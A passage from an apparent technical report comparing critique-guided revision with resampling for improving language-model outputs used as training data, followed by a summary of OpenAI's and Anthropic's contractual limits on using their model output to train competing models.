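In practice, p should be lower for questions the generator has already failed, because failures concentrate on hard questions. On CodeContests, the trained critic repaired about 5.1% of the failed programs. Two fresh attempts would match that if each attempt had a 2.6% chance of success. The generator solved 7.9% of all problems on its first try, but its success rate on a second try at the failed ones could be much lower, and Xie and colleagues did not measure it.

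Li and colleagues compared critique with resampling, using eight new attempts per task in each condition. Late in training, attempts guided by the critic scored an average of 7.54 points higher than the original attempt on the shopping task, while attempts without a critique scored 0.23 points higher. In the science environment, the gains were 3.78 and 0.34. This is good evidence that the critiques improved a typical attempt, but we can learn little from it about sampling with a filter, because a developer would keep the best of several fresh attempts, while their average should be close to the original score. The critic also saw the official score of the attempt it was criticising.

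Sampling looks best on questions that the generator sometimes gets right, and it requires no setup. Verma's small programming models even did better when they started afresh than when they went back to their failed programs. Critique is more useful where sampling fails, as on the questions that Zhang and colleagues' base models got wrong in every attempt. It therefore makes sense to sample a few answers first and generate critiques only for questions where all of them are wrong.

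Fresh answers suit supervised fine-tuning better than preference pairs, though, since pairs work best when the two answers are closely matched.

### Limits on training with a provider's output

The formula doesn't include contractual limits on using another company's model as the critic. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, customers may not use output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". ConductAtlas (2026), a record of changes to companies' terms, lists a newer version in force since 1 January 2026, so the current wording may differ. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid access to its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

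Neither restriction depends on whether the provider's text ends up in the training set. OpenAI's definition of output covers critiques, so a developer who uses one to guide revisions is arguably using output to develop the model, even if the generator writes all the text it is later trained on. The same argument applies to a judge's verdicts. The main uncertainty is what counts as competing, which the OpenAI agreement doesn't define.

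The 2025 agreement allows two exceptions. Customers may use output to fine-tune models through OpenAI's own services. They may also use it to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models. A private filter that sorts revisions into good and bad might qualify, but a general-purpose generator would not, and a critic that writes advice probably wouldn't either. The customer owns the output, but the restriction still applies. OpenAI can suspend a customer who breaks it, and the agreement's usual exclusion of liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, doesn't protect that customer.

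Using an open-weight critic avoids these agreements, but its licence may set other conditions. Self-critique by a model the developer already has the right to train adds no new restrictions, unless a commercial model then filters the revisions.
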